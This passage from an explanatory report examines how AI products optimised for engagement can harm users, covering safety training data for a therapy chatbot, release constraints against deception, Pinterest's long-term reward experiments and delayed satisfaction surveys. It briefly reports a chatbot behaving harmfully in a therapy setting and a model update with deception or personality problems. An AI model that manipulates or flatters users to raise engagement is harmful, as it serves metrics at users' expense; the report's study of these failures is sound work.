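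Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, they improved the chatbot's results on standard tests but did not reduce its harmful behaviour much.

A company can also apply a constraint when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI has committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test results are good. Under such a rule, the testers' doubts might have stopped the April 2025 update, but only if someone had judged them serious enough.

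### Rewarding longer-term outcomes

Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures, has tried to reward behaviour that predicts whether people return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its live tests on a recommender. Return visits are too rare and too delayed to use as labels for single recommendations, and the same problem arises when scoring a language model's responses.

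The team studied people who had been active on at most one day a week, to find which behaviour came before a lasting increase in activity. Once the team adjusted for how much each person had seen, people who clicked more or glanced at more kinds of content were less likely to become regular users, though without the adjustment they were more likely to. Saving pictures and exploring related ones in depth still predicted regular use. These are only correlations, like the one between hearts and retention at Meta.

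The resulting rewards produced small gains. Rewarding recommendations that led to later downloads and screenshots increased successful sessions by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. A successful session is one with at least one action such as a save, search or click. The related reward for later saves raised successful sessions by 0.16%, and the team also reports a rise of about 0.1% in weekly active users. The paper calls its results statistically significant but gives no margins of error.

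One early version penalised pictures that people opened and closed within a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home page improved at first, but over a longer period less regular users became less engaged and less likely to return. A shorter test that measured only averages would have missed this harm. The team then shortened the limit to half a second for those users. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and the trends in active users were positive for both regular and less regular users.

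In Kleinberg's model, return visits are a better guide to what users want than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But they show only that a visit is worth more than staying away. Users return whether their net benefit is 1 or 5, so a company could remove most of the value before anyone left. Wang and colleagues measured engagement and return visits but didn't ask whether people were satisfied.

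### Asking users later

A company can ask randomly chosen users, a day after a conversation, whether it was worthwhile. Choosing users at random avoids favoring those who tend to click feedback buttons, and waiting a day lets people consider whether the advice worked or the booking was actually made.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check more plentiful data, such as engagement. If product changes that increase engagement tend to lower satisfaction, a company should rely less on engagement. It can also compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. In their model, satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests content that is valuable but hard to stop viewing. The company can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare that with the time they actually spent. But it shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted time, because it could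 do that by driving people away.

They report no live test of these ideas, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A live test would need about 8,000 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 72%. If one person in ten replied, the company would have to ask 80,000 people per version. A company with a widely used chatbot could do this before a major release, but few companies could collect enough answers to compare many small changes.

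Survey answers can also serve as labels for a reward model, but there would be far fewer of them than clicks or reactions. Aouad estimates that a small set of labels supports only a little optimisation before quality stops rising. Surveys also have biases, since the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and some will say what they think they ought to feel. A delayed survey is therefore more useful as a check on a finished generator than as another score to maximise.
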